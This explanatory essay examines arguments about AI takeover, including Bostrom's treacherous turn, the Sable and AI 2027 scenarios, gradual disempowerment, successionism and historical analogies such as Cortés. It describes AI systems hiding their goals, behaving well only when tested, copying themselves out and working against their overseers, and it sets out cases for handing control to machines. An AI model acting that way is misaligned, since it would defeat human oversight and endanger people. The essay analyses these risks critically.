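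The story holds only if great intelligence is compatible with almost any goal, most goals give a machine reasons to gather resources and avoid interference, and one system gets far ahead of everyone else. The treacherous turn itself depends on how well a dangerous AI can hide its goals. Suppose engineers think there is a 10 percent chance that their system has hostile goals, and that a friendly system always passes their test. If a hostile system would fail half the time, a pass lowers the chance of hostility to about 5 percent. But if a hostile system would always pass too, the chance stays at 10 percent no matter how often they repeat the test.

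Such perfect deception would have to appear without an earlier clumsy stage, in which failed attempts would alert the system's makers and give them something to study. Bostrom answers that a system that improves itself fast enough may pass through this stage before anyone notices. His account of deception therefore relies on Good's intelligence explosion. Engineers have a better chance of catching deception if progress is slower, or if they can examine a system's internal workings as well as its behaviour.

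The computer scientist Ernest Davis doubts that more intelligence must mean much more power. Bostrom argues that a modest gain in brain size made humans dominant, but Davis replies that the much larger gains before humans appeared had no such effect. He suggests that an elephant is far more intelligent than a mouse but can't control the mouse's life. This is a fair objection to treating intelligence as a single quantity that determines power. It is weaker against Bostrom's list of particular abilities, since a machine that could out-hack and out-plan everyone else would have power whatever its general intelligence.

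### Three accounts from 2025

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute tell a story close to Bostrom's but draw a much stronger conclusion. In their story, a company called Galvanic trains an AI called Sable, which hides what it can do and copies itself onto outside computers. According to The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, Sable then releases a virus that seems mild but causes hundreds of rare cancers, because it knows people will turn to AI for cures. AI researchers are among the first targets. Humanity eventually dies out.

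Yudkowsky and Soares argue that someone playing a much stronger chess program can expect to lose without predicting a single move, so their case does not depend on that particular virus. Sable has a lasting memory and gets better the more machines it runs on. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes for a retelling of the story, drops both features and suggests that stronger versions of existing technology might be enough for a takeover.

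The conclusion depends on what training produces. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that engineers grow an AI without being able to choose its goals, and that a sufficiently smart one will have goals that conflict with human survival. The first claim is easier to defend than the second. Training may well produce goals the engineers didn't intend, but a system with such goals could still care enough about people to leave them alive, or be content with limited aims. The argument in *If Anyone Builds It* requires nearly every such failure to be fatal. *The end is nigh*, The Spectator's review, found the argument urgent but poorly developed. Yudkowsky and Soares's remedy still follows from their premises, because if the first failure kills everyone, stopping development is the only safe choice.

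*AI 2027*, which the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025, puts dates on a similar danger. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with four co-authors. A fictional company, OpenBrain, uses AI agents to speed up its own research, and China steals one of its models. By autumn 2027, a system called Agent-4 does AI research better than any human, and the company's safety staff find signs that it is working against them. News of this leaks, and a small committee of company leaders and officials must decide whether to slow down.

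The scenario has two endings. In one, the committee fears that China will catch up and votes to keep using Agent-4, which builds a successor loyal to itself. The successor wins the government's trust, oversees a huge expansion of robot factories and kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. In the other, the committee restricts Agent-4 and has its engineers build systems whose reasoning people can read. Humanity survives, though a handful of people hold enormous power.

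The doubtful part of *AI 2027* is its timetable. AI goes from coding better than the best programmers to superintelligence in about nine months, which requires Good's feedback loop to be very strong. The authors said at publication that their typical estimates were somewhat later than 2027. In December 2025 they released a new model that put the full automation of coding about three years later, mainly because they expected less help from AI before that point. In the spring of 2026 they moved their estimates earlier again. Forecasts like this have missed before, as when Good predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. A missed date counts against a forecaster's model of speed, but it is weak evidence about what a machine like Agent-4 would do if someone built it in 2035.

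Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan raise a broader objection about speed in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change. Even a brilliantly designed factory needs land, permits, suppliers and trained staff. This is a serious problem for a story in which the world changes within months. One reply is that a machine that seizes computers or manipulates people does not have to wait for institutions to adopt it. Another is that fear of a rival can speed up adoption, as it does for the government in *AI 2027*. The scenario has to assume that fear would overcome all those delays, but whether it would is an open question.

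The slowness of institutions is a weaker objection to *Gradual Disempowerment*, in which companies and governments stop needing people and so stop listening to them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this could happen without a single great advance in AI. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies the danger as unintentional and spread across many agents. Shutting down one bad system would not remove it, so most protection would have to come later, from managing how AI enters society and ensuring people's needs are met.

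It is less clear why people would let this happen while they still had votes, property and obedient AI advisers to warn them. Kulveit and colleagues point to competition between countries and between companies, in which each competitor can see the danger but be unable to stop alone. That is plausible, but societies have sometimes solved such problems, for example by banning child labour even though each factory owner profited from it. Jedlička objects that gradual scenarios assume technology will advance without interruption while people lose influence, even though anticipation alone might upend society first.

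| Account | Speed | Motive | Where people could choose otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Too fast to correct a mistake once the system is capable enough | Goals that training produced by accident | Before anyone builds it |
| *AI 2027* | Months, once AI automates AI research | Agent-4 protects its own goals, while people fear China | When the committee votes on slowing down |
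| Kulveit and colleagues | Gradual, with no single leap | No hostile motive needed, because competition is enough | At many points, but only by acting together |

The disagreements matter for policy. Better tests might save the people in *AI 2027*, where the staff catch Agent-4 in time to act, but would do little for those in *Gradual Disempowerment*, where every AI system may work exactly as its owner wants.

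### The case for machine successors

Successionists accept much of this plot but question whether it is a tragedy. Butler's letter contains an early version of their view. The machines he describes feel no jealousy, greed or guilt, and people come to look up to them as everything the best and wisest person could hope to be.

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec argued seriously that machines would become as complex as humans within a century and then surpass them. He saw these machines as humanity's descendants, made by its culture instead of its genes. Like grown children, they would leave to seek their fortunes while humanity, their aged parent, faded away. People who did not want to fade away might join the machines. Moravec imagined a robot surgeon replacing a conscious patient's brain with a computer simulation, layer by layer, until the patient's mind ran on a machine.

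Later defenders have given two rather different arguments. The philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), starts from a moral duty to give future generations a much better world when doing so requires comparatively little sacrifice from us. He argues that if people could create artificial beings with far better lives than humans have, they should engineer human extinction and leave the planet's resources to those beings, which would not have to seize anything.

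Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training AI by reward, thinks humanity will inevitably be succeeded by AI, and perhaps by enhanced humans too. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave four premises: no single authority speaks for humanity, researchers will work out how intelligence works, they will not stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He also thinks people can choose whether to see their successors as offspring to be proud of.

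This view has some merit. Every generation of humans gives way to another, and few people think their great-grandchildren must closely resemble them. If a machine could love, discover things and enjoy its life, the fact that it was made of metal would be a poor reason to treat that life as worthless. The physicist Max Tegmark recounts that Google co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of being a "speciesist" for favouring humans over digital life.

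But Shiller's case depends on the successors having experiences, and nobody knows how to check that. If they felt nothing, humanity would have given up its future to machines for which nothing could go well or badly. His case also depends on the harm being small for the people whose world would end, many of whom would not agree to it. Sutton's first premise is weaker than it looks, because governments have restricted nuclear testing without agreeing on how to run the world. Even proof that succession is inevitable would not show that it is good, since death is also inevitable and people still seek medical treatment to delay it.

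Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, replied to Moravec and to the inventor Ray Kurzweil in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an essay for *Wired* magazine in 2000. He doubted that a person copied into a machine would still be that person, or even human, and he thought robots would not be our children in any sense. He worried most about robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology because their products might copy themselves, so that one mistake or one malicious person could do unlimited damage. He wanted scientists to give up some lines of research altogether. This would be hard to enforce, since a country that gave up the research could not be sure that others had done the same. Moravec's comparison of robots to children has a bigger problem. Parents can expect children to share some of their values because they are the same kind of creature and spend years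 together, but companies build AI to sell or to win wars, and nothing in that process guarantees that it will care about what its makers cared about.

Moravec's promise that minds will outlive their bodies has led some critics to treat the whole subject as religion. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, argues in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) that Moravec, Kurzweil and others repeat the pattern of Jewish and Christian apocalypses, in which a corrupt world is replaced by a perfect one and believers receive new bodies. Warnings of AI takeover also fit the pattern, with prophets, a last judgement and a small group who foresaw the end.

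The resemblance is real, and it may explain why the stories appeal to people and why their tellers keep announcing dates, but it does not show that the stories are false. An astronomer who found an asteroid on course for Earth would also be announcing the end of the world, and the right response would be to check the orbit. Thorstad disputes a premise about research productivity, and if he is right, Good's argument for an intelligence explosion fails no matter who makes it. Geraci's argument is about where the story came from. It gives people a reason to be suspicious of claims they cannot check themselves, but they still have to examine the premises.

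### The 2026 dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, AI companies quarrelled publicly over whether people should give up control. The news site Axios reported on November 25 that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to hand authority to superintelligent systems. Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI* summarises their reported view as a belief that people will and should hand over control safely instead of fighting to keep it. On November 22, Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, had written that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that offering a cure for cancer in exchange for all future control would be "a terrible sales pitch".

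Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, but Axios stood by its report. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduces his post, in which he compares government by AI to autocracy. Autocrats have always promised faster and better decisions, he writes, and even if they were right, people should not trade away self-determination for efficiency. The Straits Times reported this alongside his earlier remarks that people would want to turn things over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases", made in February, and that AI systems would be leaders who ordered humans around, a prediction from 2024.

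Amodei says his critics confuse AI doing a task, such as driving a car or designing a drug, with AI governing a country, and that he supports only the first. CIOL's *Dario Amodei Defends Human Control Over AI, Rejects Surrendering Decision-Making to Machines* reports that he also sees danger in letting AI improve itself faster than people can follow. With this distinction between tasks and governing, he answers the charge that he wants machine rule, but not the argument of Kulveit and colleagues, in whose story nobody hands over a government at any particular moment. If AI systems drafted the laws, advised the ministers and ran the tax office, each could be doing a task, and elected officials might still find it very hard to overrule them.

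The quarrel also shows how often people in this debate attack one another's motives. The critical essay in Noema argues that stories of superintelligence serve the companies that tell them by making those companies look like the natural guardians of a dangerous technology. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, similarly accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of using fear to win rules that would favour the company (Albergotti, 2025, *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*). Albergotti thought Clark and Amodei meant what they said. The commentator Liron Shapira agreed that Anthropic's staff were sincere, but thought that made the company's mission hypocritical, since it went on building AI.

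A company's commercial interest is a good reason not to take its word on how dangerous its product is or who should regulate it. But commercial interest can't fully explain warnings of AI takeover, since Butler and Turing had no AI to sell, and Yudkowsky and Soares want the companies to stop. Companies can also profit from reassuring the public. According to Yeni Şafak, Anthropic's competitors worry privately that talk of ceding control will increase political opposition, which gives them a reason to disown the idea in public. Amodei dismissed some of the industry's talk of human agency as "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" by companies that keep releasing products to automate more human work.

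## Historical analogies: conquered peoples, displaced species and replaced workers

Nobody has seen a superintelligence take over, so people who argue about it turn to the closest precedents, citing the Aztecs, gorillas, Neanderthals and carthorses. A displacement analogy is an argument that humans would fare against superior AI as an earlier group or species fared against a stronger rival.

### How to test an analogy

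Suppose a drug damages the livers of mice, and a chemist warns that it will damage human livers too, because both species have an enzyme that turns the drug into a poison. The analogy is good if that enzyme caused the damage in mice and people do have it, unless people also have a second enzyme that breaks the poison down. Similarities unrelated to the damage, such as having two ears, don't affect whether the analogy is good.

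The philosopher Mary Hesse called the known similarities between two cases the positive analogy and the known differences the negative analogy. She called whatever nobody had checked yet the neutral analogy, and she thought scientists learned most from it.

For each argument to hold, the feature in the third column of the table below must have caused the outcome, and AI must share that feature. The last column gives a difference that would make the argument fail.

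| Case | Who stands for AI | Feature that carries the conclusion | Difference that would break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conquest of the Americas | A few hundred Spaniards | A modest edge in technology and cunning | The edge was large, or germs and local allies did most of the work |
| Gorillas | Humans | Greater intelligence | People design AI, but gorillas did not design people |
| Neanderthals | Modern humans | Slightly better planning or cooperation | Neanderthals died out for other reasons |
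| South American marsupials | Northern mammals | More efficient use of resources | People can make laws about who gets resources |
| An anthill in the way of a dam | The builders | Great power combined with indifference | AI cares about people, or needs them |
| Horses | Engines | Cheaper work | People own property and vote |

### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

In Bostrom's takeover scenario, the machine's abilities exceed those of the rest of civilisation combined. Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027* (2025), argued in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020) that a takeover might need much less.

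Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec capital, Tenochtitlán, had more than 200,000 inhabitants and dominated an empire of several million. Cortés entered the city as a guest, took the emperor hostage and ruled through him. When a Spanish force twice the size of his own came to arrest him, he defeated it and recruited the survivors. The city's people then rose up and drove him out, killing many of his men. He returned to the city in May 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, and conquered it.

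Francisco Pizarro had only 168 soldiers when he reached the Inca empire in 1532. The Inca empire was larger than the Aztec empire but was suffering from a civil war and an epidemic. Pizarro promised the emperor peace, then ambushed his retinue, took him captive and gave orders through him for months before killing him. Pizarro then ruled through puppet rulers, and Spain fully controlled the region by 1572.

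The third conqueror, Afonso de Albuquerque, usually had about 1,000 Portuguese soldiers. He set out to capture strategic ports around the Indian Ocean, which carried most of the world's trade. His enemies also had gunpowder, and in several battles they had more cannons than he did.

Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can occasionally conquer a large part of the world quickly, even if it has a minuscule share of the world's resources, knows very little about the place it is invading, is bitterly divided, and has technology and cunning that are better "but not that much better". An AI might therefore need only better software for drones, missile defence, hacking and propaganda, rather than swarms of microscopic robots. The war could also be between humans. In one version Kokotajlo suggests, people with AI advisers defeat people without them, and by the end the advisers are giving the orders.

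Most of this depends on the second handicap, which military historians give reason to doubt. Bret Devereaux puts Native American armies thousands of years behind those of the Old World in military technology, though often not in other fields. The most important advantages were old ones, such as horses, steel and infantry trained to fight in close formation, and he thinks a Roman legion would have had many of them if it could have crossed the Atlantic. Kokotajlo replies that he doubts 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico even if Cortés had given them all his equipment and trained them to use it. He guesses that experience of conquest was also needed. Perhaps it was, but the gap in equipment could still have been large.

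The most common objection concerns disease. Matthew Barnett, a researcher who studies the future of AI, argued that smallpox and other Old World infections were the main cause of the conquests. The timing fits his argument better in Peru than in Mexico. An epidemic killed the Inca emperor and his heir before Pizarro arrived, and Pizarro exploited the civil war that followed over the succession. Smallpox reached Tenochtitlán only in the autumn of 1520, after Cortés had held one emperor hostage and fled the city. It killed the new emperor within months. In replies to readers, Kokotajlo adds that it also struck Cortés's allies.

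He also argues that if disease cuts an empire's strength by 90 percent, a force outnumbered 10,000 to one is still outnumbered 1,000 to one, and its victory still needs explaining. Barnett replied that when a society loses nine-tenths of its people, its chain of command and its harvests fail too. Both men were arguing about a more extreme case than the real one, because neither empire had lost that many people when its capital fell. The highest estimates of deaths cover repeated epidemics over many decades.

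Kokotajlo wrote the essay from Wikipedia articles, as he admits in *predictions questions about conquistadors*, a follow-up in which he recorded his expectations before reading further so that he could not adjust them afterwards. For a while he qualified his conclusion with the words "in times of chaos & disruption, at least", but he withdrew this compromise after reading three long history books. He should probably have kept it, because Pizarro arrived during a civil war and Cortés found subject peoples ready to revolt. Both conquests are therefore better precedents for an AI takeover during a war or a collapse than for one in quiet times.

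Kokotajlo's best reply to Barnett is that neither plague nor civil war explains Afonso's success. That is true, but Afonso conquered ports rather than empires, and Portuguese warships could beat almost any other ship in the region. Kokotajlo writes that Afonso completed his plan by 1513, but that year Afonso attacked Aden, the port that guarded the Red Sea, and failed when his scaling ladders broke. Spices continued to reach Europe through the Red Sea. Afonso therefore shows how a small force can put pressure on a rich region by holding a few places that its trade must pass through, which is narrower than conquest. An AI that controlled payment systems or data centres might be in a similar position.

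The objection about allies is at least as serious as the one about disease. Even by the lower estimate of his allies' numbers, Spaniards made up little more than 1 percent of the army that took Tenochtitlán. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), the historian Matthew Restall attributes the Spanish victories to disease, steel weapons and divisions among native peoples, and thinks the invaders would probably have failed if they had lacked any one of these. For the Tlaxcalans, who supplied many of the troops, it was a war against a hated neighbour in which the Spaniards were useful allies. Kokotajlo counts winning allies as part of the conquerors' cunning. Whoever deserves the credit, the role of allies makes the analogy more worrying in one respect, because an AI could probably also find people who would accept its help against their enemies.

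Kokotajlo answers the objection that he picked only the winners by arguing that three such victories by men from one small corner of Europe can't be a coincidence. But he underestimates the number of failed attempts, which he says were few. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated in 1520, marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, of whom four survived. Hernando de Soto brought some 600 men to the same region in 1539, lost about half of them and conquered nothing. Chinese fleets beat the Portuguese off Guangdong in 1521 and again in 1522. These defeats are consistent with Kokotajlo's conclusion, which he qualifies with "occasionally", but his three cases can't show how often such attempts succeed.

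The conquerors also had support from home. Kokotajlo notes that it was small compared with what Spain or Portugal could have sent, but admits that claiming to speak for a great king may have got Cortés and Pizarro their first audiences. An AI that had escaped from its makers would have no such backing, though one working for a government might.

Even if every historical detail were right, the Spaniards' success would be evidence only about what a small force can do. They wanted gold and land before they set sail, so their success gives no reason to think that an AI would want to take over.

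### Gorillas, Neanderthals and marsupials

Comparisons with other species involve a much wider gap in ability. Gorillas and humans share ancestors that lived about ten million years ago, and gorillas now survive only where people let them. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell asks whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with much more intelligent machines, which he calls the "gorilla problem".

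Humans were cleverer than gorillas for hundreds of thousands of years without threatening them much. The danger came with farms, guns and logging roads, which people built by cooperating in large numbers and passing on what they learned. The gorilla comparison therefore overstates the role of intelligence alone. This is only partly reassuring, because AI systems learn from the written record of that cooperation and can run as thousands of copies.

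Unlike gorillas, who had no say in how humans turned out, people can influence how AI is built. Russell therefore treats the gorillas' fate as a design problem rather than a forecast. He proposes building machines that are uncertain about what people want, which gives them a reason to ask and to accept correction.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, made the same comparison into an explicit argument in *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020). His "second species" argument has four premises: people will build AIs much more intelligent than themselves, those AIs will be autonomous agents pursuing large-scale goals, the goals will conflict with human ones, and the AIs will therefore gain control of humanity's future. Humans would then be only the second most powerful species on Earth. With its premises written out, the argument no longer depends on the comparison with animals. A critic who thinks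 that companies will build tools without large-scale goals, for example, can reject the second premise directly.

People who think a small advantage is enough for one species to displace another cite the Neanderthals. Neanderthals made tools, hunted large animals and had brains about as big as ours, yet they disappeared around 40,000 years ago, within several thousand years of modern humans spreading across Europe. But the cause is still in dispute. In a 2019 simulation study, Krist Vaesen and colleagues found that inbreeding, the difficulty of finding mates in small groups and bad luck might have been enough to wipe out such a small population, even without competition from modern humans. The Neanderthals also didn't vanish completely, since most people outside Africa get roughly 2 percent of their DNA from them.

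Hans Moravec, the roboticist who saw machines as humanity's children, also compared them to animals that wiped out other species, in a passage Bill Joy quoted at length in his essay for *Wired*. South America was once full of marsupials, including pouched versions of rats, deer and tigers. When land joined the continent to North America, northern species with slightly better metabolisms and nervous systems wiped out almost all of them in a few thousand years. Moravec thought robots in a completely free market would do the same to people, because competing robot industries would drive up the price of matter, energy and space until humans could no longer afford to live.

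Palaeontologists now give a different account. South America's native hoofed animals were not marsupials. Its large pouched predators had no close match in the north for much of their history, and Francisco Prevosti and colleagues concluded in 2013 that they had declined before the big northern carnivores arrived, so competition probably did not wipe them out. More than a hundred species of opossum still live in Latin America, and one has spread as far north as Canada. The northern animals did better on the whole, but they did not win the quick and total victory that Moravec's analogy requires.

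Moravec's economic argument may still be right, since it does not depend on the comparison with opossums. He also pointed out that people have a way out that animals do not. Real markets are not completely free, and governments could tax the robot industries and support people in comfort, perhaps for a long time.

### Ants in the way, and ants in charge

Stephen Hawking used ants to argue that an AI could harm people without malice. A person in charge of a hydroelectric project does not hate ants, he wrote, but if there is an anthill in the area to be flooded, that is too bad for the ants. Bostrom's paperclip maker does harm in the same way. But the comparison leaves open whether an AI would be as indifferent to people, since people, unlike the ants, would have made the AI and trained it to please them.

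People sometimes protect small animals, but they can also withdraw that protection. In the 1970s the discovery of a small fish, the snail darter, held up the nearly finished Tellico Dam in Tennessee, and in 1978 the Supreme Court ruled that the law protected the fish. Congress then exempted the dam from the law, and the valley was under water by the end of 1979. Biologists had moved some of the fish to other rivers, where they survived.

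The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer uses ants differently in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* He assumes that the ants have somehow got people to serve them, and asks what success would look like. He answers with seven imaginary memoirs by humans who serve ants.

In the first memoir, people build bridges for the colony and spear anteaters but never study disease, so they can't help when the ants start dying. In the second, people have learned to enjoy killing anteaters so much that they farm them and release them beside the colonies so they can spear them. Later versions add safeguards. People restricted to answering questions cannot explain infection to an ant, and those restricted to actions that ants recognise can lead a sick ant away but can't develop a fungicide. In the last memoir, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences debates what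 ants would want if they understood physics, and sends some ants through space at close to the speed of light.

Conitzer concludes that the ants' concepts are too limited to guide so powerful a servant well, and that ours may be too. He admits that the analogy fails in other respects, since ants could never have brought this situation about and AI, unlike humans, did not evolve. Neither flaw matters much here, because he is not predicting who will win. Language is a more important difference. A patient expert can explain a good deal to a person, and an AI might be able to explain more, whereas nobody can explain a fungus to an ant. Conitzer considers this reply but suspects that some important things are beyond human understanding. He also suspects that many researchers who talk about superintelligence mean something more modest, for which the ants would be the wrong comparison.

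### What happened to the horses

In the early 1980s the economist Wassily Leontief predicted that human labour would lose its importance, as farm horses had when tractors arrived. In *A Farewell to Alms* (2007), the economic historian Gregory Clark reports that the number of working horses in England peaked at 3.25 million in 1901, long after the railways had taken over long-distance transport, and fell below two million by 1924.

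Clark's explanation answers a common reassurance about AI by showing that people could still have useful work to do but not earn enough from it to live on. Economists point out that, because of comparative advantage, people can still find work in whatever machines are least superior at, even if machines become better than people at everything. The same principle held for horses, and there was always some wage at which they could have stayed in work. But if a horse's work was worth, say, £20 a year and its feed cost £25, its owner would be better off without it.

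The analogy with horses replaced by tractors holds up fairly well for wages, but it is much weaker for what would happen to people. Horses had no income except their keep and no say in whether anyone bred more of them, whereas people can vote for pensions or break machines, as the Luddites did.

Ownership could make a large difference. Suppose the poorer half of a country receives 15 of every 100 units of income, all of it in wages, and owns 2 percent of the country's wealth. Machines then eliminate wages and make the economy ten times larger, so that all 1,000 units go to owners in proportion to their wealth. The poorer half now receives 20 units, up from 15. If the economy only doubles, the poorer half receives 4. It may also be worse off if the price of land or food rises faster than its income, which was Moravec's fear.

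Voters could make up the difference through taxes if governments still listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that governments would listen once they no longer needed people's work. Pensioners are an encouraging precedent, since most have stopped working but are still among the voters politicians most want to please. But they used to work, and their children pay taxes. Countries that live on oil revenue are a closer comparison. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, while several monarchies around the Persian Gulf have used their oil money to keep citizens comfortable without giving them much power. If that pattern applies to AI, the institutions a country has before machines take over the work will matter a great deal.

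### Intelligence as an excuse for rule

Most of these comparisons assume that the more intelligent side wins. Cave traces how this assumption came to seem natural to powerful people. Aristotle argued that people who have reason should rule and that those who lack it are slaves by nature. Christian Europe mostly justified power in other ways, such as piety and inheritance, but the idea returned in the seventeenth century, when European colonisers needed a reason to rule other peoples. In the nineteenth century Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", tried to show that mental ability was hereditary and determined success. During the First World War, American psychologists gave intelligence tests to 1.75 million army recruits. One of them, Carl Brigham, used the results to rank races, and later admitted that his analysis was baseless.

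Cave thinks this history helps explain both the fear of domineering machines and why affluent white men have been so prominent in warning about superintelligence. Their position has long rested on a claim to superior intellect, so a machine with greater intellect would force them to give up either the position or the claim. In *The War of the Worlds* (1898), H. G. Wells explicitly compares the Martian invasion with what European settlers did to the people of Tasmania.

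Clever machines might be able to rule even if cleverness gives people no right to. Cave's history is a stronger objection to particular analogies than to that claim. Conquerors had a strong incentive to credit their victories to superior minds, and Kokotajlo's emphasis on Spanish cunning comes close to repeating their version. If smallpox and Tlaxcalan soldiers account for much of the Spanish victory, the conquest of Mexico is weaker evidence that intelligence brings power than it first appears.

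### Thirteen risks with precedents

In January 2026 the economist James Miller published a far larger collection, written with extensive help from AI. He lists thirteen ways superintelligence could go wrong, including power-seeking, deception, races between rivals and systems too important to switch off, and gives historical or biological precedents for each. He aims to show that these fears extend patterns that have already done serious harm.

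One of Miller's better cases is the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Engineers wrote software that recognised when a car was undergoing an official test, cut its emissions during the test and let them rise again on the road. Investigators documented the software in detail. Miller compares this with an AI that behaves well whenever it detects an evaluation. The comparison is close because both programs distinguish a test from normal use and change their behaviour to match. The main difference is that people at Volkswagen wrote the cheat on purpose, whereas an AI would have to acquire one in training. The scandal shows that such a program can fool regulators for years, but not how often training would produce one.

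Miller's Maginot Line analogy is much weaker. France built these fortifications along its border with Germany, and in 1940 the German army went around them through the Ardennes forest. Miller treats this as an example of how strict oversight selects for deception. But the French were not overseeing or training the German army, and the Germans had been their enemies from the start. The episode shows that opponents look for undefended routes, which has little to do with how a cooperative system might learn to deceive.

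Miller's collection also cannot show how common betrayal is, because it lists betrayals without the cases in which people stayed loyal. As examples of hired soldiers who turned on their employers, he gives Rome's Praetorian Guard, the Ottoman Janissaries and several others. He does not mention the Pope's Swiss Guard, most of whom died defending him during the sack of Rome in 1527.

### Are analogies evidence?

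Barnett, who had raised the objection about disease, later made a broader case against most analogies in arguments about AI risk. He complained that people choose them for the picture they create. AI researcher Ajeya Cotra had compared training an AI to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when young but could "tear off your face when it's an adult". Barnett asked why the animal should be a chimpanzee rather than a golden retriever. He argued that either comparison shows only that an outcome is possible, not that it is likely, yet leaves the audience with a vivid and specific picture of how AI will behave. He wanted people to argue from evidence about AI systems themselves.

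Barnett then described the future he expected, in which AIs are "born directly into our society" and people shape them to fill human roles. One critic replied that this was also an analogy, with AIs as children, and that it was worse than an open comparison because readers might mistake it for a technical argument. Barnett answered that he had labelled the passage a picture, not an argument. Others said that people can't think without analogies, especially about machines nobody has built yet. Another defender argued that only the point of the comparison matters, not the choice of animal. A physics textbook can compare an electromagnetic field to a shaking string without anyone objecting that fields aren't made of string.

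The last reply is right about textbooks, because physicists can check their comparisons against equations and experiments. Nobody can yet check most claims about superintelligence this way, so listeners are more likely to accept everything a comparison implies along with the point it was meant to make. Asking Barnett's question about the retriever is therefore a useful habit even for people who reject his conclusion. Dogs are friendly because people bred them for it over thousands of years, but nobody has done this with chimpanzees. Researchers can examine how training changes what AI systems do to learn whether training an AI is more like breeding a dog or raising a chimpanzee.

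Some forecasters have tried to estimate probabilities by counting precedents. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collects reference classes, which are groups of past events similar enough to supply a starting estimate, but concedes that superhuman AI is "in a real sense unprecedented". For the conquests, the estimate depends heavily on which cases are counted. Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso's captured ports give three successes out of three. Adding Narváez, de Soto and the Portuguese defeats off China makes it three out of six, and a longer list would change the figure again. None of these fractions is the probability of an AI takeover, because people dispute whether AI belongs in the class at all. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* points out another difficulty, which is that stories usually have short, simple chains of causes, while real events have many causes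 at once. The story of 500 men conquering an empire, for example, leaves out most of the people who fought.

A single good precedent can refute a claim that something never happens. Pizarro's conquest of the Inca, for example, is evidence against the claim that a small force cannot defeat a vastly larger one. Precedents also suggest what to investigate. The Aztec case raises the question of which groups might side with an AI against their rivals, and the case of horses raises the question of whether people's property and votes would keep their value once their work had lost it. The Volkswagen case suggests a method. The cheating came to light after researchers at West Virginia University measured the cars' exhaust on ordinary roads rather than in the official test. People who evaluate AI can similarly compare how a system behaves in an obvious test with how it behaves in ordinary use.

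## Human resistance in the stories and in politics

Stories of human resistance differ most in when people act. Some characters destroy or ban the machines before the machines can rule, some fight on as guerrillas after losing, and some accept machine rule.

In Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872), people act before any machine in the country can think or fight. The learned writer who compares machines to red clover asks whether it would be safer to "nip the mischief in the bud", and he persuades the country. The Erewhonians destroy everything invented in the past 271 years. That limit is just long enough to include a kind of mangle used by washerwomen, which they had argued for years over whether to spare. By the narrator's account, a civil war between machinists and anti-machinists halves the population. The anti-machinists are fighting only other people, so they don't need a machine to make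 a mistake.

Frank Herbert's novel *Dune* (1965) takes place about ten thousand years after the Butlerian Jihad, a crusade against computers and robots. The crusade left behind a commandment, "Thou shalt not make a machine in the likeness of a human mind", and a profession of people trained to do the work of computers. Herbert hardly describes the fighting and never explains how the humans won, but one character says they fought because people had handed their thinking to machines in the hope of becoming free, and this "only permitted other men with machines to enslave them". In a prequel from 2002, Herbert's son Brian and Kevin J. Anderson turned the crusade into the more familiar story of a revolt against a ruling machine mind.

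Stories in which guerrillas win rely much more on convenient plotting. In *The Terminator* (1984), a defence network called Skynet starts a nuclear war and herds the survivors into camps. It keeps some alive to load bodies, and John Connor teaches them to break out and fight. Facing defeat, Skynet sends a killer robot back to 1984 to murder Connor's mother before he is born. Connor sends a soldier to protect her, and the soldier becomes Connor's father. The humans are brave and well led, but they win because Skynet kept some prisoners alive and its attack on Connor's mother led to his birth.

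The machines in *The Matrix* (1999) keep people alive as a power source, which makes little sense because a body gives off less energy than its food contains. They occupy the captives' minds with a simulated world, whose rules the hero, Neo, learns to break. In a sequel he discovers that the machines have already destroyed the rebels' city five times and let people rebuild it, so his revolt is part of how they keep control. In the end, Neo is able to bargain with the machines because a program called Smith has escaped their control and threatens them too. He offers to stop Smith in return for peace.

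In the *Battlestar Galactica* television series that began in 2003, robots disable most of the human fleet through its networked computers. The Galactica keeps working because it is so old that its computers aren't linked. Some of the robots later change sides.

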